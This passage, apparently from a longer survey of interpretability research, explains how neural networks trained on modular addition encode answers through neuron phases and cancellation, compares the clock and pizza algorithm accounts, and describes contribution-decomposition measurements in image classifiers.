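He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions and left the weights alone:

| Activation function | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| \|u\| | 100% | 0.000 |
| u² | 100% | 0.000 |
| u⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| u⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| exp(u) | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| u | 4.1% | 4.25 |
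| u³ | 3.6% | 3.89 |

Guessing would give 4.3%, so the last two networks have learned nothing about addition. Their functions, u and u³, are both odd, meaning that they change sign when their input does. All the other functions have an even part, which stays the same when the input changes sign.

The difference comes from the phases. Raising a neuron's total input to an odd power produces waves whose phases are odd multiples of φ, and an even power produces even multiples. Multiplying by the outgoing wave then shifts each phase up or down by 2φ. The sum over neurons cancels every wave whose phase is not zero after this shift. An odd multiple of φ shifted by 2φ is still an odd multiple, so the waves from odd powers always cancel.

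The failure of u is weak evidence by itself, because with a linear activation the output is a function of x plus the same function of y, and no network of that form can give the right answer the highest score on every pair. The success of |u| is stronger evidence. Switching from ReLU to |u| removes the linear half of every neuron's contribution and doubles the other half. The two halves have exactly the same size in each neuron, so He and colleagues removed half of the sum, as measured by the absolute size of its parts, and the network still answered every question correctly. We would expect this if the linear halves had been cancelling each other.

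They do not cancel perfectly, though. If they did, the network with activation u would give every output the same score and have a loss of 3.14. Its loss is 4.25, so what remains after they cancel differs between outputs.

### How the phases line up during training

To follow the phases during a grokking run, He and colleagues used a relation-first average, the mean of |sin(2φ−ψ)| over all the neurons. It is 2/π, about 0.64, when the two phases are unrelated and 0 when ψ = 2φ. But it is also 0 when 2φ and ψ differ by 180°, which reverses the sign of the wanted term. The mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) distinguishes the last two cases, since it is 1 when ψ = 2φ and −1 when 2φ and ψ differ by 180°.

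The blind spot matters little in this network, because training pushes neurons away from it. Write D for 2φ−ψ. For squared activations and small weights, He and colleagues derived approximate equations for each neuron:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

Under the last equation, D moves towards zero from either side. If D is exactly 180°, it doesn't change, but even the smallest deviation from 180° grows. The first two equations show that the waves grow fastest when D is near zero.

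He and colleagues also explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, each with its own D, and the frequencies grow independently at first. They proved that if all the frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate (with high probability and under mild conditions). They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain the parts that will succeed. A relation between two phases within a neuron thus predicts, before any training, which frequency the neuron will end up with.

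In the grokking run, the phases were already roughly aligned by the end of the memorisation stage. Test accuracy was then about 70%, all of it from memorised answers. The network adds the encodings of x and y, so it has to give (3, 8) and (8, 3) the same answer, and about 70% of the held-out pairs appeared in the training set in reverse order. The network got all the other held-out pairs wrong.

The remaining change was mostly a clean-up within neurons, in which weight decay removed the weaker frequencies. He and colleagues tracked this by computing, for each neuron, the sum of the fourth powers of its frequency components divided by the square of the sum of their squares, and then averaging over neurons. This measure is high when a few components dominate. So most of the change in even a well-chosen phase measure can happen before the network generalises.

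### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) described the same cancellation earlier. The team trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to add on a 59-hour clock. They fixed attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so that it averaged the two inputs and left the rest of the computation to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The main network used four of the 29 possible frequencies, and at each neuron's main frequency, ψ was again almost exactly 2φ.

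Yip and colleagues wanted to know how the ReLU layer gets from these waves to the right answer. Within a frequency group, let s = ω(x+y)/2 and t = ωj. Apart from a factor |cos(ω(x−y)/2)| that the whole group shares, a neuron with phase φ contributes

ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ)

If infinitely many neurons covered the circle evenly, their sum would become an integral over φ. Substituting θ = s + φ gives

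∫ cos θ · cos(2θ + t − 2s) dθ, for θ from −π/2 to π/2

The limits are ±π/2 because ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative. The product of cosines equals half the sum of cos(θ + t − 2s) and cos(3θ + t − 2s). The first of these integrates to 2cos(t − 2s) and the second to −⅔cos(t − 2s), so the result is

½(2 − ⅔) · cos(t − 2s) = ⅔ cos(ω(x+y−j))

This is the term we want, and it does not depend on φ. (If cos(ω(x−y)/2) is negative, the neuron's input changes sign. Shifting φ by half a turn undoes this and leaves 2φ unchanged, so the integral is the same.) The derivation requires φ to run over the whole circle, which makes the population phasor zero.

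A real network has a limited number of neurons, and Yip and colleagues treat each one as a rectangle in an approximation to the area under a curve. The neuron's phase gives the rectangle's position, the curve gives its height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width. Where the curve is below the axis, rectangles count as negative area.

They checked every input and found that the rectangles missed the true integral by 3% to 5% of its average size. This error is smaller than the spacing of the phases would suggest. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between independent random phases also have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so the spacing looks nearly random. About 116 phases fit round the circle at this spacing, and if all the rectangles had the same width, 116 random phases would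 typically miss by around 30%. The trained weights must therefore compensate somehow. Perhaps wider rectangles fill the larger gaps, or crowded stretches sit next to sparse ones, in which case their errors partly offset each other, as Yip and colleagues point out.

They also wanted a guarantee that covers all 3,481 input pairs without running the network on each. The curve is never steeper than 2, which limits how far it can stray from the top of a rectangle. They could add up these worst cases, with an allowance for small departures from ψ = 2φ, in a single pass through the neurons. The results below are for the |u| half of ReLU, because the linear half integrates to zero and so gives no nonzero value to compare an error with.

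| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, relative to the integral | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed upper limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Any limit below 1 is informative, because replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 1. Still, the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, partly because the calculation assumes the steepest slope everywhere, and partly because it adds up the sizes of the errors, while in the network errors with opposite signs cancel. Yip and colleagues did not find a fast way to account for this cancellation.

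Yip and colleagues then trained 150 more transformers from different random starts. Counting the original, 100 of the 151 networks had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron (leaving aside neurons whose largest component was a constant), and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. In 78 of the 100, ψ followed 2φ closely at all the main frequencies. The actual errors were below 0.1 in 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency (82%). So the account fits most of these networks but not all. They also count the phases of 54 of the 100 networks as roughly uniform, because the mean gap exceeded the standard deviation. That test can't distinguish even spacing from random spacing, because the mean gap between random phases is also close to the standard deviation.

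The one-frequency description is also a simplification. In about 84% of the neurons in these networks, the second-largest wave had twice the main frequency, and its input phase was usually close to 2φ + 180°. This smaller wave helps on difficult questions, where cos(ω(x−y)/2) is near zero and the main wave almost vanishes for the entire group, whatever the phases are. The second wave is then at full strength, and its integral adds (π/2)·cos(ω(x+y−j)) times the wave's height to the score. This contribution also depends on a relation between phases within each neuron.

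### Square waves and wrong labels

Swaroop trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97, with separate incoming weights for the two numbers. The training set contained 30% of the pairs, and the main experiments used 15 random starts. Most of the incoming weights were close to one of two values, one positive and one negative, and switched between them like a square wave, whereas those in the other two studies followed a smooth cosine.

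A square wave still has a main frequency and phase, which Swaroop read from its largest wave component. About nine in ten neurons had a clear rhythm, and Swaroop called these structured. Removing the others changed the accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. In every structured neuron, the three sets of weights had the same frequency, and the output phase was very nearly the sum of the two input phases, φ_out = φ_a + φ_b. The circular correlation between the two sides, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.9986. If both inputs have the same phase φ, the relation becomes ψ = 2φ, where ψ is the output phase.

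Swaroop also trained networks on data with up to 30% of the labels wrong, then rebuilt the networks using only each neuron's frequency and three phases. The rebuilt networks had perfect square waves as incoming weights and cosines as outgoing weights, with all the heights set to 1 and no biases (constants that a neuron adds to its input). Swaroop did this both at the end of training and when the network had first memorised 99% of its training data.

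| Wrong labels | Trained network | Rebuilt from end of training | Rebuilt just after memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

Swaroop could thus use the phases in a network that scored below the 1% expected from guessing to build a network that was 95.8% accurate. The last column is equally striking, because the networks themselves got almost none of the held-out pairs right just after memorisation.

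As a control, Swaroop applied the same rebuilding procedure to random weights, and accuracy was about 1/97, the same as guessing. The procedure therefore doesn't supply the answer itself. It takes the output phase from the outgoing weights and never sets it equal to φ_a + φ_b, so that relation has to be in the trained weights already. The control is also a large-scale version of the comparison between networks A and B on the seven-hour clock, because random weights also have phases all round the circle. If the trained phases are as evenly spread as those that He and colleagues measured, both rebuilt networks have phasors near zero, the same wave shapes and the same heights. They differ in how the phases are paired within neurons, and only the network rebuilt from trained weights can add.

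Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The experiment shows that the weights contain the right phases early on. It is less clear whether the original network was using them, because the rebuilding also removes everything else that affected its answers. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, the accuracy just after memorisation, with no wrong labels, fell from 85.2% to 55.2%. Keeping them made little difference at the end of training.

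Swaroop also trained networks with other activation functions, using three random starts for each. They all obeyed the same relation except those with tanh, an S-shaped odd function, for which the correlation between φ_out and φ_a + φ_b was only 0.048. Swaroop's plot for tanh showed two clean lines, one for neurons with φ_out = φ_a + φ_b and one for neurons that were off by exactly 180°. When Swaroop ignored half turns, the correlation rose to 0.97. The mean of exp(i(φ_a + φ_b − φ_out)) would not reveal this pattern if the two kinds of neuron were about equally common, because their terms would cancel. The measure used by He and colleagues, |sin|, would detect it because a half turn doesn't change |sin|, though this same property makes the measure ambiguous elsewhere.

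Swaroop did not explain the tanh result, which may be due to the biases. Adding half a turn to both input phases flips the sign of a neuron's input but leaves φ_a + φ_b unchanged, so the wanted term averages to zero when the activation function is odd and there is no bias. A bias moves the neuron onto a curved part of the S-shaped tanh curve, which bends one way for positive biases and the other way for negative ones, so the outgoing wave would have to be inverted in one of the two cases.

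### How many neurons it takes

In Swaroop's calculations for cosine weights and random phases, one neuron's average contribution to the right answer is 0.135, only 0.28 times its standard deviation. The average follows from the integral above. Averaging ⅔ over the circle gives ⅔ ÷ 2π = 0.106, and multiplying this by the average height of the neuron's input wave, 4/π or 1.27, gives 0.135.

With N neurons, the right answer's score therefore averages 0.28√N standard deviations above zero. It must exceed the scores of 96 wrong answers, the highest of which is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The right answer's average score reaches that level at about 80 neurons, where the network should be right roughly half the time. The table extends this estimate to other widths, treating the scores as independent and normally distributed, and compares it with the accuracy of the random-phase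 networks that Swaroop built.

| Neurons | Estimate, cosine waves | Measured, cosine waves | Measured, square input waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 96 | 58% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| 128 | 72% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 192 | 89% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 256 | 96% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 384 | 99.7% | 99.87% | 99.92% |

The estimate stays within about three percentage points of the accuracy throughout, so the sum of many weak, noisy contributions is enough to explain it. Square input waves do slightly better because their signal-to-noise ratio is higher, at 0.30.

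He and colleagues call the process majority voting, but with cosine weights there is no majority. On a given question, about half of the neurons are inactive, a quarter raise the right answer's score and a quarter lower it. An active neuron's contribution is proportional to cos θ · cos 2θ, with θ between −90° and 90°. The contribution is positive when θ is within 45° of zero, where cos θ is also larger, so the neurons that raise the score together raise it by more than the others lower it. With square input waves, three quarters of the neurons are inactive, but most of the active ones, three in four, raise the right answer's score.

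The amount of cancellation depends on which output we look at. In a cosine network with 256 neurons, the right answer has a gross contribution of about 63 and a net contribution of 35, so its cancellation factor is only 1.8. A wrong answer has a similar gross contribution, 66, but a net contribution of around 8, positive or negative, so its factor is about 8. Someone who measured only the right answer's output would conclude that little cancels in this network.

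Training improves on random phases. Swaroop rebuilt networks with 256 neurons, taking only the frequencies and phases from training runs without wrong labels. These networks were 99.92% accurate, compared with 98.5% for random phases and the same wave shapes, so training must have arranged the frequencies and phases in a way that cancels more noise. In a separate test with three random starts for each width, the trained networks themselves reached more than 99% with 192 neurons, while random phases give 94% at that width.

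### Phase averages as a measure of progress

Researchers have proposed many quantities that are meant to change inside a network before or while it groks. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how each pair of activations varies together. From its eigenvalues they compute the share p_k of the total variation that lies along each of d directions. They then compute the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k and divide it by log d. The result is 1 if the variation is spread equally over all d directions and 0 if it all lies along one.

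In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, this entropy dropped below 0.61 in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before the network generalised. But it also dropped in simpler networks without attention that never generalised. A measure based only on activations leaves out the outgoing weights, so it could not distinguish networks A and B on the seven-hour clock.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) contains the closest thing to a phase average. Its main measure is the average similarity between the attention patterns of a transformer's attention heads, the parallel units that each control which positions to draw information from. In the standard set-up, this similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking and then fell to 0.88, while accuracy stayed high. Verma also recorded a Kuramoto coherence, another name for the resultant length R,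 but did not base the main results on it. The oscillators in Verma's analogy are attention heads, so the coherence was apparently an average over heads rather than neurons.

None of these studies tracked R over neurons during a grokking run, so its failure as a measure of progress is inferred from the measured phases. Random starting weights give an R of about 0.15 in a group of 47 neurons, and the averages in the trained network of He and colleagues were close to zero, so R would differ little between the start and end of training. Their equations suggest that R also stays low in between. The rates of change depend on 2φ−ψ and never on φ alone, so no direction on the circle is favored, and phases that start evenly spread stay that way.

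But those equations assume squared activations, small weights and a complete set of training pairs. In a grokking run, at least a quarter of the pairs are left out of training, and R could rise temporarily while the network memorises the pairs it is trained on. Anyone with weights saved during such a run could check this by computing R for each frequency group.

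## Evidence that grouping neurons can reveal what single neurons obscure

Averaging phases hides how a modular-addition network works, but studying neurons one at a time can also mislead. Researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn one algorithm for modular addition or several, and the best evidence for a single algorithm comes from studying neurons in groups.

The disagreement is about universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task arrive at similar solutions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes a weak form, that networks converge on the same algorithm, from a strong form, that their internal representations converge too. If even the weak form fails for a task as simple as modular addition, researchers may have to analyze each network from scratch.

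### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. Some had ordinary attention, which weights each input by an amount that depends on the inputs. Others had constant attention, which simply adds the inputs' embeddings (the lists of numbers a network learns to represent each hour). In the networks they analysed, the embeddings placed the hours around circles, one for each frequency.

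From there, they argued, a network could go on in two ways. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds angles:

1. Place x and y on a circle, at the angles ωx and ωy.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the angle ω(x+y), using cos ωx · cos ωy − sin ωx · sin ωy = cos ω(x+y) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Compare this point with the point for each output j, which gives j the score cos(ω(x+y−j)).

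Step 2 multiplies one input by the other. Ordinary attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs, but constant attention can't. Zhong and colleagues proposed that networks with constant attention use a different method, the pizza algorithm:

1. Place x and y on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which is cos(ω(x−y)/2) · (cos(ω(x+y)/2), sin(ω(x+y)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
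4. Compare the result with the point for each output, which gives j the score |cos(ω(x−y)/2)| · cos(ω(x+y−j)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. ReLU neurons can do step 3 because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). Yip and colleagues derived an integral that describes how a whole layer does it.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for points on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two hours are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but nearly opposite pairs produce only a weak signal.

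### Two measures of a whole network

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to sort networks automatically. To compute one of these, gradient symmetricity, a researcher picks two inputs, x and y, and one output, calculates how the output's score responds to small changes in each input's embedding, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of responses. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over many such combinations (100 random ones in the original study). In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal clock with circles of equal size, the similarity is the mean of cos(ω(x−y)) over the network's frequencies, which averages to zero over all pairs.

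Distance irrelevance uses only the score of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of that score among input pairs with the same difference, x−y, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference fully determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect.

Both measures average over inputs rather than neurons, and they treat everything between the embeddings and the outputs as a single unit, so phases that cancel between neurons can't distort them.

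A network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.36% and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues also edited the constant-attention network so that its embeddings kept only one circle. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As they strengthened attention, networks shifted from pizza-like to clock-like values, with wider networks needing stronger attention to shift. They concluded that small changes in set-up can lead a network to a different algorithm.

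### Pizza models with clock-like scores

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's output scores and the pizza formula only 86%, even though the network had constant attention and so should have used the pizza algorithm. When they counted only the |u| half of each ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

The smaller wave that most of these neurons carry, at twice their main frequency, accounts for the discrepancy. If its height is r times that of the main wave, a frequency group gives the correct answer a score of roughly

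⅔|cos(ω(x−y)/2)| − (π/2) · r · cos(ω(x−y))

Without the smaller wave, this score ranges from 0 to 0.67, depending on the difference between x and y. With r = 0.21, it stays between 0.33 and 0.5, which is much closer to the constant score of a clock. The second term comes from the linear half of the ReLU, so the |u| half alone looks like a pizza. For a general output j, the second term is

−(π/4) · r · {cos(ω(2x−j)) + cos(ω(2y−j))}

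These are the same waves that produce the false peaks at 2x and 2y, but with the opposite sign, so the smaller wave cancels part of that error. No arrangement of the main phases could remove the error while x and y share a phase.

Zhong and colleagues had seen circles at twice the main frequency, which they called "accompanying pizzas", and derived the same formula for them. They thought these circles had little effect on the network's answers, because the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy and the accompanying ones alone gave 16.7%. But accuracy depends only on which output scores highest, so it doesn't show how much the smaller wave changes the scores.

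Distance irrelevance wouldn't show it either. It measures the share of the variation in the correct answer's score that is unrelated to x−y, not the size of that variation. In the formula above, the score still depends only on x−y, so the measure is 0 for any r.

### One template for different circuits

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier researchers had mistaken differences between neurons for differences between algorithms. They trained transformers with both kinds of attention, and plain networks without attention, with up to four layers. They compared the networks at the level of single neurons, frequency groups and whole networks.

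In the first layer, the total input to nearly every neuron was close to cos(ωx + φ_x) + cos(ωy + φ_y), whichever kind of network it came from. The neurons look different mainly because they have different frequencies. For example, a neuron of frequency 17 on a 59-hour clock seems to respond erratically as x goes from 0 to 58. But 7 × 17 is 2 × 59 + 1, so each step of seven hours moves the neuron's wave by two full cycles plus 1/59 of a cycle. If we list the hours in steps of seven, the response becomes a single smooth wave. After McCracken and colleagues reordered the hours this way, neurons from a plain network, a pizza network and a clock network looked alike.

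McCracken and colleagues described a frequency group using cosets, which are sets of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. On a 66-hour clock, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to all hours that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. On a 67-hour clock, it responds differently to every hour, but almost identically to hours six apart. They call a run of such hours an approximate coset, and they proved that each first-layer neuron of this form activates on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer.

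Each group therefore narrows down the answer, and the network combines the groups. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a 91-hour clock, for instance, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and a remainder of 10 after division by 13. The network uses an approximate version, in which each group gives some answers higher scores than others. It adds these scores to find the answer, rather than intersecting sets of possible answers as the theorem does.

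The approximate version needs few frequencies. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random on an n-hour clock, the correct answer leads every other output by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > {2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)} / {ln(π/δ) − 1}

Four frequencies are enough to give a lead of one tenth with a probability of one half on a 59-hour clock, and seven are enough on a clock with 59², or 3,481, hours. In trained clock, pizza and plain networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of hours.

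Only networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every available frequency. This fits the earlier experiments, in which the network of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies and the transformer of Yip and colleagues used four of 29. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or learned embeddings makes a network use only some of the frequencies, but they do not know why.

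The unification is partly a matter of definition, because a ReLU neuron that receives a single wave is active around the wave's peak, and the hours around the peak form an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their template allows different implementations, and compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. So a clock and a pizza could both follow the template but combine x and y differently. The stronger evidence is that first-layer neurons have the same form in every kind of network, which the clock account did not predict.

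### The shape of a frequency group

In a later study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much of the same team examined whether the representations match as well (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took all the neurons in a frequency group and treated each neuron's total input for a pair (x, y) as one coordinate of a point. A 59-hour clock has 3,481 such pairs, and the resulting points form a shape.

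The relation between the two input phases inside each neuron determines this shape. If φ_x = φ_y = φ in every neuron, a neuron's total input is

(cos ωx + cos ωy) · cos φ − (sin ωx + sin ωy) · sin φ

Only the two sums in brackets depend on the inputs, so however many neurons the group has, the points fill a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ_x and φ_y vary independently, four quantities depend on the inputs, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the circle that a pure clock would produce in this layer.

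The three-neuron network A on the seven-hour clock illustrates the benefit of grouping. For 2 + 3, its neurons receive total inputs of −1.12, −0.66 and 1.78. The first neuron's input is not enough to identify the answer, because it is also −1.12 for 5 + 4, which is 2 on that clock. The average over the three neurons is not enough either, because it is zero for every question. But we can recover the two sums in brackets by using all three inputs together. Multiplying each input by the cosine of its neuron's phase, adding the products and taking two thirds of the total gives −1.12. Doing the same with minus the sine gives 1.41. These are the coordinates of a point at 128.6°, and doubling that angle gives 257.1°, the position of 5 on the seven-hour clock.

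Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this analysis to trained networks, including the pizza and clock models published by Zhong and colleagues. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within the group examined, and the points formed a disc. A plain network that added the two embeddings also gave a disc, but one that received them concatenated gave a torus, with about a quarter of the variation in each of four dimensions.

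They then recorded which input pair most activated each neuron in 703 networks of each of the four types. This pair reveals φ_x and φ_y, and it lies on the diagonal x = y if φ_x and φ_y are equal. They compared the types using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.03, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 away from the concatenating network. Like a relation-first average, this method extracts the relation within each neuron before pooling neurons.

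The two kinds of transformer still differed by a small but statistically significant amount, and a few first-layer neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also carried a wave in x+y, as the clock algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Their results are strong evidence against a pure clock in the first layer, since even the original example of a clock contained a disc, but they do not show that attention makes no difference.

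### What the network-level measures detect

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed distance irrelevance, as well as gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an output. Plain networks that added the embeddings had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, as expected of the pizza algorithm, and those that concatenated them had the reverse. Since none of these networks has attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the measures only detect whether φ_x and φ_y differ within neurons.

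Transformers with ordinary attention ranged widely between the extremes, and neither measure always distinguished them from transformers with constant attention. On average, however, gradient symmetricity differed clearly between the two kinds, so the original measures reflect a real difference between the networks, although it is one of degree.

This affects how to read a recent use of distance irrelevance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a 31-hour clock with different learning rules (ways of turning errors into weight changes) to see whether all the rules led to the same algorithm. The share of variance that each formula explains could not settle this, because the clock and pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in the other's artificial scores. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run,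 so they ruled out the pizza algorithm.

That conclusion looks sound. With 31 pairs for each difference, scores that varied at random would give a value of about 0.98, so the difference between the inputs had essentially no effect. But these networks concatenate their two inputs, and such networks get high values even without attention. We would expect this result from neurons with separate phases for x and y, so it is not evidence that the networks multiply their inputs in the way Zhong and colleagues described.

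The measure also stayed the same when the number of neurons contributing to the computation changed greatly. Sager and colleagues estimated this number as (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the length of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights. The estimate equals the total number of neurons if all the lengths are the same, and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. It was about 154 out of 256 under a standard learning rule, and rose to 254 when they gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size.

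Sager and colleagues deleted neurons from both versions of the network, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights. The standard network stayed above 90% accuracy until it had lost 62% of its neurons, while the more evenly spread network fell below that level after losing 20%. Distance irrelevance can't predict this difference, because it depends only on the outputs of the intact network.

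### Grouping without averaging phases

The useful step in these studies was to sort neurons by frequency and keep each neuron's phases. In a group with evenly spread phases, the population phasor is zero and the disc is complete. If all the neurons had the same phase, the phasor would have length 1, but the disc would collapse to a line. The group would then contain no more information about the inputs than a single neuron.

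*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same arrangement in a generalized form of modular addition, where each frequency is a list of numbers. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency and aligned phases, but the phases were spread uniformly across neurons. Grouping neurons by frequency therefore makes sense for this wider family of tasks, and averaging their phases would fail for the same reason.

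The group's shape alone doesn't determine what the network computes, because it depends only on incoming weights. Networks A and B on the seven-hour clock have identical incoming weights, so their discs are identical, although A computes x + y and B computes −(x + y). The shapes traced by their output scores also match, because one is a mirror image of the other. This does not undermine the comparison by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, whose networks all learned to add, but a researcher who did not know the task would also need the outgoing phases. McCracken and colleagues include outgoing phases in their description of a neuron, where the output phase is φ_x + φ_y.

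Signs also matter, because neurons with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 neurons in one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that help it add and fall into groups by frequency. An automatic method recovered these groups using the absolute value of the cosine similarity between neurons, which treats a neuron and its mirror image as similar even though their average would be zero. The model remained accurate when these 28 were the only active neurons in the layer, but reversing their signs was destructive.

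## Measurements in image classifiers and a model of the retina

For networks that do modular addition, researchers can describe a neuron with a frequency and a few phases, then use trigonometry to work out which contributions will cancel. They have no comparable formula for the neurons of a network that recognises photographs, so they have to measure those neurons' contributions on real images to find out whether they cancel.

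### Contributions in deep networks

In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's contribution is its activation times its outgoing weight. Image classifiers have many layers, so an early neuron's effect depends on how all the later neurons respond. One could replace the outgoing weight with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. But the gradient only describes what happens near the current input. Suppose the output rises with a neuron's activation until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so the activation times the gradient is also zero, even though removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0.

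Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for input pixels, gets round this by moving the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its real value x:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

If h_m is the activation of neuron m and y is the output, the neuron's contribution is

C_m = ∫ (∂y/∂h_m) · (dh_m/dα) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In practice, we divide the line into small steps, multiply the change in activation at each step by the gradient there, and add up the products. In the example above, the gradient is 1 while the activation rises from 0 to 1 and 0 after that, so the contribution is 1, as it should be.

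The contributions of a layer add up to the change in the output because of the chain rule, which gives the rate of change of the output along the line:

dy/dα = Σ_m (∂y/∂h_m) · (dh_m/dα)

Integrating the left side gives y(x) − y(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the C_m, so the two are equal. This property, called completeness, holds for any layer that all the information has to pass through. In a transformer, information can bypass a layer's neurons by staying in the residual stream, so the neurons' contributions account for only part of the change in y.

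### CODEC

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* applies this measure to the convolutional image classifier ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B, and models of the retina. Melander and colleagues call their method CODEC, for "contribution decomposition". They ran ResNet-50 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed how much each neuron contributed to the network's highest score.

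All the neurons in a channel of a convolutional network apply the same filter, each at a different position in the image. CODEC adds up their contributions to get one number per channel, and positive and negative contributions can cancel in this sum. An edge filter, for example, might raise a score where it responds to an animal and lower it where it responds to the background.

Melander and colleagues therefore also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In the early layers, the sizes of the two totals were highly correlated, so channels that raised the score a lot also lowered it a lot. The correlation weakened through the network, and channels in later layers tended to either mainly raise or mainly lower the score. They suggest this may be because edges and textures at different positions carry overlapping information, which early channels remove by contributing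 both positively and negatively.

This suggests that a channel's net contribution hides more cancellation in early layers than in late ones, but a correlation doesn't measure how much. If every channel's positive total were ten times its negative total, the correlation would be perfect, but the cancellation factor (gross contribution divided by absolute net contribution) would be only 1.2.

The next step in CODEC is to look for channels that act together. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, learns a set of patterns called modes and rebuilds each image's list of channel contributions, c, as

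ĉ = Dz

Each column of D is a mode, and z gives the strength of each mode for that image. The autoencoder sets any strength below a threshold to zero, so each image uses only some of the modes. With three times as many modes as channels, the reconstructions explained 85% of the variance on average. The autoencoder was trained without class labels, yet its modes, which group channels together, corresponded to classes more closely than single channels did.

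But the modes can't show channels cancelling one another's effects, because Melander and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on positive contributions and D has no negative entries. A mode can only identify channels that raise a score together.

### Deleting channels

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by finding the one most correlated with each class, then deleting either that mode's strongest channels or all the other channels. Deleting 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes for "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows accurately but nothing else. Over a random sample of classes, they could stop the network recognising a class by deleting fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than when they used modes built from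 activations. Deleting the channels of all dog-related modes in layers 12 to 15 also removed the network's ability to classify dogs.

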